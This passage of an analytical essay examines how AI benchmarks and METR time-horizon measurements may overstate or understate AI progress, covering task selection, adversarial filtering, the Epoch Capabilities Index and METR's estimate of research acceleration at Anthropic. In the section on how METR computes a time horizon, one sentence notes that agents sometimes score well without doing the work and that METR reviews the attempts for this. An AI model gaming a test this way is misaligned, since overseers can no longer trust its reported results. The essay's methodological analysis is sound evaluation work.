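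The benchmark also needs enough tasks of each kind. All 43 benchmarks together covered only 56.5% of the work categories that Wang and colleagues used, and reweighting can't make up for a category with no tasks. Giving more weight to a category with few tasks also makes the score less precise. If the benchmark in the example has 100 tasks, only ten are not AI-friendly. Reweighting raises those ten tasks' share of the final score from 10% to 80%, which increases the standard error of the new model's score from about 3 points to about 9. An evaluator who wants to measure performance on messy work therefore has to collect more messy tasks.

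Even a correctly weighted score is uncertain, because another sample of tasks would give a different result. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. When NIST analysed 22 leading models, the uncertainty was larger for the wider population, and some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark but not in the population. Even the wider estimate covers only questions like those in the benchmark, so a precise estimate for all coding questions of a certain type does not measure performance on legal work.

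Evaluators can apply the same reasoning to difficulty. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, place each question on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). They then calculate W, the average distance one would have to move the questions to match a target spread of difficulty. If one model's lead over another never changes faster than L points per unit of difficulty, then

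|lead on the benchmark − lead on the target| ≤ L × W

With L at 50 points and W at 0.1, the measured lead could be wrong by up to 5 points, enough to reverse a lead of 3. W was at least 0.1 in 10 of the 25 benchmarks studied when the target was an even spread of difficulties. The even spread is meant as a neutral default for evaluators who don't know which difficulties matter, so it may not resemble real work.

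A benchmark can also miss a gain. On two editions of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions a year, the five largest gaps between questions of neighbouring difficulty cover about half of the difficulty scale. If a model improves only on problems whose difficulty falls inside one of those gaps, its score will not change, however many times the evaluator repeats the test. Sun and colleagues added three rewritten questions to each of eight benchmarks, which reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

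### Tests built from questions that models fail

Task selection can also make AI look worse than it is. Phan and colleagues sent a question to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. A designer tests it on 1,000 questions, discards the 500 or so it gets right, and publishes the rest. The model's recorded score on the published test is 0%. When the designer runs the same model again, it scores about 50%. The score rises even though the model hasn't improved, because the designer kept only the questions it happened to get wrong the first time.

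The size of this rebound depends on how much luck was involved. If *p* is the model's chance of success on a question, its expected score on the second run is

average of p(1 − p) / average of (1 − p)

When *p* is 50% for every question, this gives 0.25 / 0.5, or 50%. The result is zero when the model always solves some questions and never solves the others, because only the questions it never solves are kept. Requiring more failures usually shrinks the rebound. If the values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the model scores 33% on the second run when the designer required one failure and 14% when the designer required five.

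Phan and colleagues mention this kind of noise as one reason models scored above zero on Humanity's Last Exam, even though the questions had been chosen to defeat them. But it cannot explain much of the later progress. Scale Labs reports that all the models it measured scored below 10% when the test came out, and those scores already included any rebound. By November 2026 the best score was 54.8%.

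A filter can also make the models used for filtering look unusually weak. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), researchers looked for multiple-choice legal questions that models could answer from the options alone. They filtered the test until Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 scored only 20.4% this way. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which played no part in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items. Some of that difference may reflect a real advantage in spotting clues in the options, but the comparison is unfair to Haiku because the researchers had removed questions it got right.

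When a designer keeps only the questions a model fails, faulty questions are especially likely to survive, because a right answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. If 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, a model that solves 90% of the sound questions will fail 95 of them, along with all 50 faulty ones. Keeping only these failures raises the share of faulty questions from 5% to 34%, so even a perfect model could score no more than 66%. As models approach that limit, their scores will level off even if the models are still improving.

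Such errors can have large effects. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts checked the questions and grading in leading physics benchmarks and concluded that the published scores substantially understated what models could do. On one benchmark, a version of GPT-5.6 averaged over 87% on the questions the experts kept, compared with a reported 32.29% on the full test. The two figures cover different sets of questions, so the difference does not exactly measure the error. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing tasks with suspected flaws raised models' scores on DABstep, a data-analysis benchmark, by about 13 percentage points on average, though some of the removed tasks may also have been harder than the rest.

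Benchmark scores can overstate how well AI would do on other work, because the tasks suit AI. They can also understate how well it would do on work of the same kind, because designers kept the questions that models failed.

### Whether equal point gains are equal progress

Percentage points are a questionable unit for comparing gains. If 30 of a test's 100 questions depend on the same technique, a model that learns it may gain 30 points. If the test had included only three such questions, the same improvement would have added 3 points. Combined scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index don't avoid the problem, because their units come from the assumptions of a statistical model.

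As with task lengths, whether a trend gap appears can depend on the unit used for success rates. Suppose success rises from 50% to 80% on AI-friendly tasks and from 1% to 4% on others. AI-friendly tasks gained ten times as many percentage points, but the success rate on the other tasks grew by a larger factor, 4 compared with 1.6. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rose about fourfold on both.

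Lewis suggests that the choice of tests may explain the apparent speed-up in AI progress in 2024. Developers introduced reasoning models at about the time that many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared. By his calculation, a given difference in ability changes scores about 1.5 times as much on tests published since the start of 2024 as on older tests. Steady progress could then look like acceleration, because evaluators had moved to tests that were more sensitive to the models' strengths. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, and reasoning models may well have improved faster too.

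Some measures do have natural units. An agent's profit is measured in dollars, and a chess rating can be converted into a chance of winning. Kwa and colleagues measure time horizons in hours, and an extra hour is the same amount of working time anywhere on the scale.

Lewis replies that even if time is a natural unit for the measurement, it need not be a natural unit of capability. METR's 50% time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, that upgrade would have been a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. He argues that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so steady progress in ability would appear as exponential growth in the time horizon. On METR's tests, the time horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6 percentage points of tasks solved.

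Hours are still a sensible unit for someone who wants to know how much paid work AI could take over, since employers pay for labour by the hour. But using hours doesn't solve the task selection problem, because a time horizon measured on tidy tasks describes only tidy tasks. Evaluators can partly avoid the dispute over units by checking whether a result holds in several of them. In the weighting example, AI-friendly tasks improved more than other tasks in all three units. Success on AI-friendly tasks rose by 50 percentage points, or a factor of 2.25, and the odds of success rose by a factor of 13.5. Success on other tasks rose by 5 points, or a factor of 1.5, and the odds rose by a factor of about 1.6.

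### Checks on a reported gain

A reader can ask whether the evaluator fixed the list of tasks before seeing the results. If the list changed later, the evaluator should run the old and new models on the same version. When designers filter questions by running models on them, they should run those models again on the finished test and measure gains from the new scores rather than from zero.

The evaluator should also have drawn the tasks at random from a stated population. This is easier for some work than for others. A freelance marketplace has records of past jobs to sample from, but few companies keep a list of every decision their managers make.

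Evaluators should account for every attempt when they compare models. The physics study reported both the average success rate over four attempts and the share of questions that a model solved at least once in four. A model that has a 50% chance of solving each question would score 50% by the first measure and about 94% by the second, if its attempts were independent. Either figure can be useful, but comparing one model's average with another model's best-of-four score would show a gain even if the two models were equally good.

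Developers should publish their models' failures, including whole benchmarks on which a new model did badly. When they report AI proofs of open mathematical problems, they should also say how many problems the AI attempted, because readers can't work out a success rate from a list of solved problems alone.

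## Whether one general ability lies behind many benchmark scores

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others too, even when the subjects have little in common. Epoch AI ranked models on 17 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means the models ranked in the same order and 0 means the rankings were unrelated. The correlation was only slightly higher for benchmarks in the same category (0.79) than for those in different categories (0.68).

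The agreement between benchmark scores looks like evidence against premise two, which holds that the gains come from the features of AI-friendly tasks and not from wider ability. If models were only getting better at particular kinds of test, we might expect scores on a science exam and a coding test to agree less. The strength of this evidence depends on why the scores rise together and which benchmarks are compared.

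### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

No single benchmark can track AI progress for long, because the best models soon saturate it. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains. The index uses item response theory, a method that education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

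The index gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. An S-shaped curve links them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML with the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, both of which have a difficulty of 145.4.

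| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A ten-point improvement in capability adds 20 percentage points to a model's score on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more capability points on WeirdML and about 13 more on ARC-AGI.

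A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to fit the known scores. Models that have taken several tests connect those tests. In an invented example, an old model scores 30% on an easy test, a middle model scores 80% on the easy test and 20% on a hard one, and a new model scores 70% on the hard test. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the formula puts the middle model about 22 points above the old one and the new model about 22 points above the middle one. The new model is therefore about 45 points ahead of the old one, although they never took the same test.

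These connections matter because most possible scores are missing. The version of the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

The size of a point is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and placed every other model relative to those two. When it launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

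The index gives each model a single number because its formula assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, so this is not evidence of a general ability. How well that number predicts the scores is better evidence. In the *Rosetta Stone* analysis, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. It also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

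Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the opposite. *A Rosetta Stone* treats this pattern as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated more on code and Google more on images.

### Half the variation, and a pattern that separates Claude

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for such patterns. This method computes a weighted sum of all the benchmark scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. It then computes a second sum that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on.

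The first component captured about half the variation. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond's science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath's mathematics problems. A model that scores high on this component tends to do better on every benchmark in the data, so Epoch AI calls it general capability.

The second component was much weaker, about as large as one might expect in random data. Its largest positive weights were on tests in which a model acts as an agent: office tasks in The Agent Company, computer use in OSUniverse and OSWorld, and factory building in the game Factorio. Its largest negative weights were on two visual tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on the component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. GPT-5 was at the same end as the much weaker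 GPT-4o-mini, so the component reflects a model's strengths and weaknesses rather than how advanced it is.

The pattern lasted at least partly into 2026. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude were better at software than expected from their general index. Claude's shortfall in mathematics may have been shrinking, since the math scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general index.

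Epoch AI filled in each missing score using the five models with the most similar results, which may have made the first component look stronger. If strong models tend to score high on all the tests they took, this method will also give them high scores on tests they never took.

The choice of benchmarks matters more for the claim about AI-friendly tasks. A program can score all twelve benchmarks with the largest weights in the first component. They cover coding, science, mathematics, puzzles and games, so "general" here means general across tasks that are mostly easy to check. If management or legal negotiation required a quite different ability, the analysis could not have found it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The two models in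 the title had the highest scores on the index. This result shows a gap between index scores and performance on one organisation's work, but not whether the gap is growing.

Separate indexes for mathematics and software do not measure differences in the rate of improvement either. A model with a mathematics index of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method rescales each index to match the general one. Mathematics could therefore be improving twice as fast as everything else without the indexes showing it.

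### One ability or many investments

Epoch AI's post on the components describes two possible worlds in which scores would rise together. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities. Developers have to work on each one, and they do so because customers want models that can do many things.

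The history of AI has examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary text, but began to beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Phones are a familiar example of the contingent pattern. Camera quality and battery life rise together from old phones to new ones, without a single "phone ability" behind both. Separate teams of engineers improved them, and the company put both improvements into the same product.

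Benchmark scores alone can't show whether one general ability lies behind them. Suppose a company's scores on coding and contract review both rise from 20% to 40% to 60% over three releases. The company may have trained only on coding, with the improvement carrying over to contracts. Or it may have paid programmers for coding data and lawyers for contract data. Either could produce the same scores, so an evaluator needs to know what the company trained on, or to find a skill it neglected and see whether that improved too.

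Epoch AI took the Claude component as a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics, where it had not made a similar effort. A stronger sign is that developers spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which would be unnecessary if one general ability determined performance in all of them. This is still not decisive, because training on one industry's tasks could also improve performance on others.

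One possible test is to see whether scores on an unusual benchmark, with questions that are not in the training data, follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models trained on, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks on which leading models do badly attract more attention, which would make exceptions to the general pattern look more common than they are.

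Epoch AI still listed the cause of the correlations as an open question in August 2026. It suggested that a deeper factor, if one exists, could resemble IQ in people or could largely be the length of text over which a system can reason coherently. Longer coherent reasoning would be a real and widely useful improvement, but it would help less with a task whose main difficulty is knowing what a client wants.

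The two worlds lead to different forecasts. In the contingent world, developers have to pay for every gain. Epoch AI expects that models would still improve quite generally, but only while developers can afford to work on everything. Tasks that nobody pays to train on would fall behind. These are likely to include hard-to-check tasks, whose good training signals cost more to produce. In the deep world, those tasks would improve as a by-product of training on code and mathematics.

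Even if one general ability lies behind the scores, they need not rise equally fast. In the table above, the same ten-point gain in capability raised scores more than twice as much on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML. If performance on messy work also rises slowly with capability, improvement in a single general ability could produce quick gains on AI-friendly tasks and slow ones on messy work. Correlated scores therefore don't settle premise three.

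Training on one task could also improve some other skills more than others. Training on software, for example, might help a great deal with data analysis, somewhat with contract review and hardly at all with film editing. Experiments that change the training and then measure other skills can test this more directly than a table of scores can.

### The benchmarks developers optimised for

Laboratories have the most reason to optimise for the benchmarks on which they publish scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found no significant difference between models' apparent capability on those benchmarks and on others (a gap of 0.12 capability units).

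These units are much larger than the points on the public index. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, a difference of 0.56. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so 0.12 units amounts to about two and a half months of progress. It is nearly as large as the difference between o3 and GPT-5, which was 0.14. The paper also gives a formula for converting capability into time horizons, by which an extra 0.12 units multiplies the horizon by

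e^(3.69 × 0.12) ≈ 1.56

A difference of that size could easily change which company appears to be ahead, since the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other. It has much less effect on the long-term trend. If the whole 0.12 was inflation and all of it appeared within one year, the true improvement that year would be 0.43 units instead of 0.55, about a fifth less. If the inflation was the same every year, it would not affect the rate.

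The comparison is therefore evidence against the idea that most of the measured progress comes from optimizing models for the benchmarks that companies advertise. The true inflation could be zero or somewhat more than 0.12 units.

It is a weaker test of premise two because developers can train for a skill without training for a benchmark. A company that trains a model on thousands of software repairs should raise the model's scores on both SWE-bench Verified and a repair test that nobody advertises. The two groups of benchmarks would then show similar progress even if the model had improved only at software repair. A better comparison would divide benchmarks by whether developers had trained on the kind of work each one tests, but outsiders seldom know this.

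### Separating a model's size from its abilities

Scores may also rise together because of model size. Larger models have more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and tend to do better on almost every test. Similarly, among children aged 5 to 15, those with larger vocabularies tend to run faster, because older children do better at both. A component analysis of the children's results would show a strong general factor that mostly reflects age.

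Kearns argues that earlier analyses of AI benchmarks made this kind of mistake. Some researchers borrowed factor models from psychology, which explain test scores by a few hidden abilities. These models leave out an AI system's size, so the main ability they find largely reflects the number of parameters. Computer scientists started instead from scaling laws, which predict performance from size, and used component analysis to extract capabilities. Their method doesn't account for measurement error, so it treats quirks of the benchmarks as differences in ability, and its main component also mostly reflects size.

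Kearns's Oxford thesis combines the two approaches in a "structured capabilities model", in which a language model's size affects its capabilities, and those capabilities affect its scores, with some random error. Kearns fitted it to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available language models. It fitted better than the factor model on measures that penalise unnecessary complexity. The dominant factor also disappeared. The structured capabilities model predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law model.

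The result suggests that a strong first component is poor evidence for a single ability. Models can do well on many tests because they are large, even if they differ in several separate skills. That fits the contingent reading better, but it doesn't rule out the deep one. Making a model larger may be how developers increase a general ability. Removing the effect of size would then remove much of that ability from the analysis, just as adjusting children's scores for age would hide that they learn as they grow up.

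The analysis is also hard to repeat on the most advanced systems, because leading companies seldom publish the size of their models. Reasoning models improved partly through reinforcement learning and longer thinking, so adjusting for size alone would miss another shared cause of higher scores.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

These questions affect how to read METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and conducting about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the estimate covers well-specified tasks, and that METR would not be surprised if the true figure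 were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main published measurement comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

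Outsiders know little about what the index contains. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic uses Epoch AI's method but adds results from its own benchmarks, and it has published the scores as a plot without the underlying numbers. *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the organisation, says the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Internal tests are less likely to leak into training data, but a company has most reason to build tests for the skills it is trying to improve, so its index may favour those skills.

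The mix of tasks can exaggerate an acceleration just as it can exaggerate a gain. Suppose an index were just an average, with AI-friendly tasks making up 90% of it, and both kinds of task had been improving by 10 points a year. If progress on AI-friendly tasks doubled to 20 points while other tasks continued at 10, the index would rise by

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 19 points

That is 1.9 times the earlier rate, even though progress on the other tasks did not accelerate. If AI-friendly tasks made up only half the index, their progress would have to rise to 28 points a year to produce the same result. The real index is not a simple average, and nobody has published the share of each kind of task, so the example shows only that a 1.9-fold acceleration could come entirely from AI-friendly tasks. EconoTimes reports that AECI tracks verifiable tasks and that METR warned that progress on broader, less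 defined work might be different.

The estimated acceleration also depends on the earlier pace used for comparison. When METR included models from every developer, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that the figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Underestimating earlier progress could have a large effect. For example, a rise of 19 points in a year is 1.9 times an earlier pace of 10 points but only 1.4 times a pace of 13.6. METR also warned that overfitting to benchmarks could have raised its estimate.

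Other evidence makes the acceleration look more substantial. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score on its public index nearly doubled in April 2024, about when METR's comparison period begins. Anthropic's recent pace is therefore about twice a rate that was probably already high by historical standards.

METR could also see unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With them included, he considers it untenable that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, though he thinks one could argue that from public models alone. Including more models makes it easier to tell a jump from a lasting change of pace, but it can't correct for a narrow choice of benchmarks.

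According to EconoTimes, METR found that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI's contribution to Anthropic's own research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it had no decisive evidence and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the size of the effect. Faster research could improve models broadly or produce more training tasks of the kinds Anthropic already knows how to check, and either would raise AECI.

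METR also used evidence other than the index, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it didn't want confidential information to help other developers. Readers can check the estimate against published benchmark results, but they can't tell how much of the redacted evidence concerned work that is hard to specify or grade.

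## Whether longer, messier and judgment-heavy tasks show the same trend

Premise three is that AI performance has improved much less on tasks without AI-friendly features than on tasks with them. Time horizons test this better than benchmark scores because they measure every kind of work by how long it takes skilled humans. An evaluator can therefore compare how long the horizon takes to double on each kind.

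### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to finish each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while testing the task.

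An AI agent then makes six separate attempts at each task. Agents sometimes find a way to score well without doing the work, so METR searches the records for signs of this, and several people review any suspicious attempts.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time people need, *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the *h* and β that best match the results, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. With an invented horizon of 8 hours and a β of 0.6, the curve gives these predictions:

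| Time people need | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 2 hours | 77% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 23% |

The same curve crosses 80% at about 1 hour 37 minutes, which is the 80% horizon. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, METR (2026) warns that the 80% figure is not an independent measurement, because a curve with only two adjustable numbers can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately. A model that improves on very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon because the fitted curve becomes flatter.

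A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length therefore leaves a lot of the variation in success unexplained, and AI-friendly features could account for some of it.

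### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the best model's horizon was about 50 minutes and that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. They found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which would rise towards infinity by a fixed date.

Models soon began to outgrow the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the larger collection as nearly saturated soon afterwards. The estimates also became less precise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The collection had few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long they would take people instead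 of timing people doing them. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on that collection are unreliable.

By June, METR (2026) had run a pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to put an upper bound on the model's ability.

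In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues tested models on a new set of harder tasks that still had checkable answers. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on them, and METR estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

If horizons had kept doubling every seven months after March 2025, they would have reached only about six hours by November 2026. Instead, they rose from 50 minutes to 27 hours, which is five doublings in 20 months, or one every four months. But the rise from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to 27 hours in November suggests a doubling time of about eight months. Neither estimate is reliable, because the figures come from different sets of tasks and the 12-hour figure is very uncertain. The safest way to estimate a doubling time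 is to run old and new models on the same tasks.

The November results are good evidence that progress doesn't stall once tasks take people more than a working day. They provide much less evidence about premise three, because a 27-hour task with a checkable answer can be as tidy as a one-hour task. Testing the premise requires varying the kind of task as well as its length.

### Messier software tasks

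Kwa and colleagues made an early attempt to test whether messier tasks show the same trend. They scored each task for messiness by counting features of real work, such as irreversible mistakes and unclear scoring, then split the tasks into a less messy group and a messier one. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but their success rates rose at a similar pace in both groups.

However, the comparison covers a narrow range of messiness. Even the messiest tasks had lower messiness scores than METR estimated for writing a good research paper, and a program could grade every task in both groups. The messier group therefore included none of the work for which developers find it hardest to build a training signal.

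The 2025 comparison is also old. The first reasoning models, which developers trained partly with automatic checks, came out only in the last few months its data covered. If such training has since improved performance on tidy tasks more than on messy ones, the comparison would not show it. METR would have to repeat the comparison with current models to find out.

### Mathematics, computer use and driving

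METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (Kwa and Cheng, 2025) estimated time horizons from existing benchmarks in fields beyond software. Horizons on competition mathematics, science questions and competitive programming were broadly similar, in both length and growth rate, to those on METR's own software tasks.

In visual computer use, where a model looks at a screen and operates ordinary programs or websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning tasks, but they were growing at a similar rate. That gap is about 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if horizons doubled every four months, computer use would have been 21 to 27 months behind.

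AI systems are far worse at office work than at software tasks, but they could still be improving equally fast at both. Someone who tried a computer-use agent in mid-2025 could reasonably have concluded that the software results did not apply to office work, but it would have been much less reasonable to predict from this that agents would remain unable to do it.

Self-driving was the exception, with a clearly slower trend. Tesla's driving system improved at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. This is weak evidence about general-purpose models because Tesla trains a specialised system for one job, but it does show that a steep trend in software need not appear in other domains.

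METR expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Its comparison of domains cannot show how the gaps between them depend on how easily work can be checked, because most of the benchmarks are graded automatically. A program can check whether an agent changed the right computer setting, just as it can check a mathematics answer. Models found computer use hard mostly for other reasons, such as having to read a screen.

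Human time may also mean different things in different domains. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculated METR-style horizons on a set of mathematical programming problems and compared them with horizons from a different formula, in which success falls exponentially with the time people need. The two methods ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar size. According to the study, such horizons are best read as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on whose times the researchers use and which problems they include. A model with a two-hour horizon in both mathematics and software is not necessarily equally good at both.

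On questions about videos, METR found little relationship between how long people needed and whether models succeeded. One plausible reason is that a person may have to watch an hour of video to answer a question that depends on a single scene. A one-hour time horizon on such questions would be weak evidence of what the model can do.

### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

METR's November report also included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. METR chose these tasks because such work matters for automating AI research. AI helps people write code for an experiment quickly, but they still have to decide which experiment is worth running.

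Accounts of the first task seem to contradict each other. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Other summaries have shortened this to "borderline useful".

Both statements can be true if they describe different things. The first is a count of the designs that METR's staff found useful, which was zero. The second is a rating of how good the newest models had become, and it had improved. "Borderline useful" is a fair description of that rating, but it doesn't mean AI had given METR an evaluation it wanted to use. The article doesn't define the bar, so a design could perhaps just meet it and still not be worth running.

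A count of zero is also a poor measure of progress. If a model produces 20 designs and each has a 5% chance of being useful, there is a 36% chance that none will be. An older model whose designs each had a 0.1% chance would almost certainly produce no useful ones, so both models could score zero even though the newer one was 50 times as likely to succeed on each attempt. The ratings are more informative because they can show improvement before any design is good enough to use.

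On the philosophical arguments, models fell short of people. METR had already been using this kind of test to evaluate new models before their release. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. Although no program can prove that a philosophical argument is good, a program can compare a model's ratings with those of human experts. Developers could also use this comparison as a training signal, which might make rating arguments more AI-friendly while producing good ones remained hard.

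Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) tried a broader test called Sunlight, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report on it. METR had already found that Mythos 5 did very well on hard software tasks, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On an open-ended research task, however, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

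METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

All of these results show that models were worse at tasks that need judgment than at coding, but they don't establish that the two improved at different rates. Going from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year is an improvement, but nobody knows how many doublings of a time horizon it equals. It might be a small step that happened to cross the bar, or as large as the improvement on software tasks over the same year.

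METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has criticised many claims about AI progress, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on real work from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

The results on the judgment tasks therefore contradict the most extreme form of premise three, that AI is not improving at all on work that is hard to check. They don't rule out the more moderate form, that it is improving much more slowly on such work. To test that, METR could have experts score designs from old and new models, without knowing which model produced them, alongside designs by people with different amounts of experience. METR could then at least describe any progress in human terms, such as the best model moving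 from the level of a new graduate to that of a researcher with three years of experience.

### Whether human time measures difficulty for AI

All of these comparisons assume that how long a task takes people is a good guide to how hard it is for AI. METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops that doubling assumption and reanalyses METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems.

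They used item response theory, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, and fitted a flexible curve relating a task's difficulty for AI to the time it takes people. The curve was close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were, on average, only slightly harder for AI than two-minute tasks.

A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. At METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, either increase would take almost two years.

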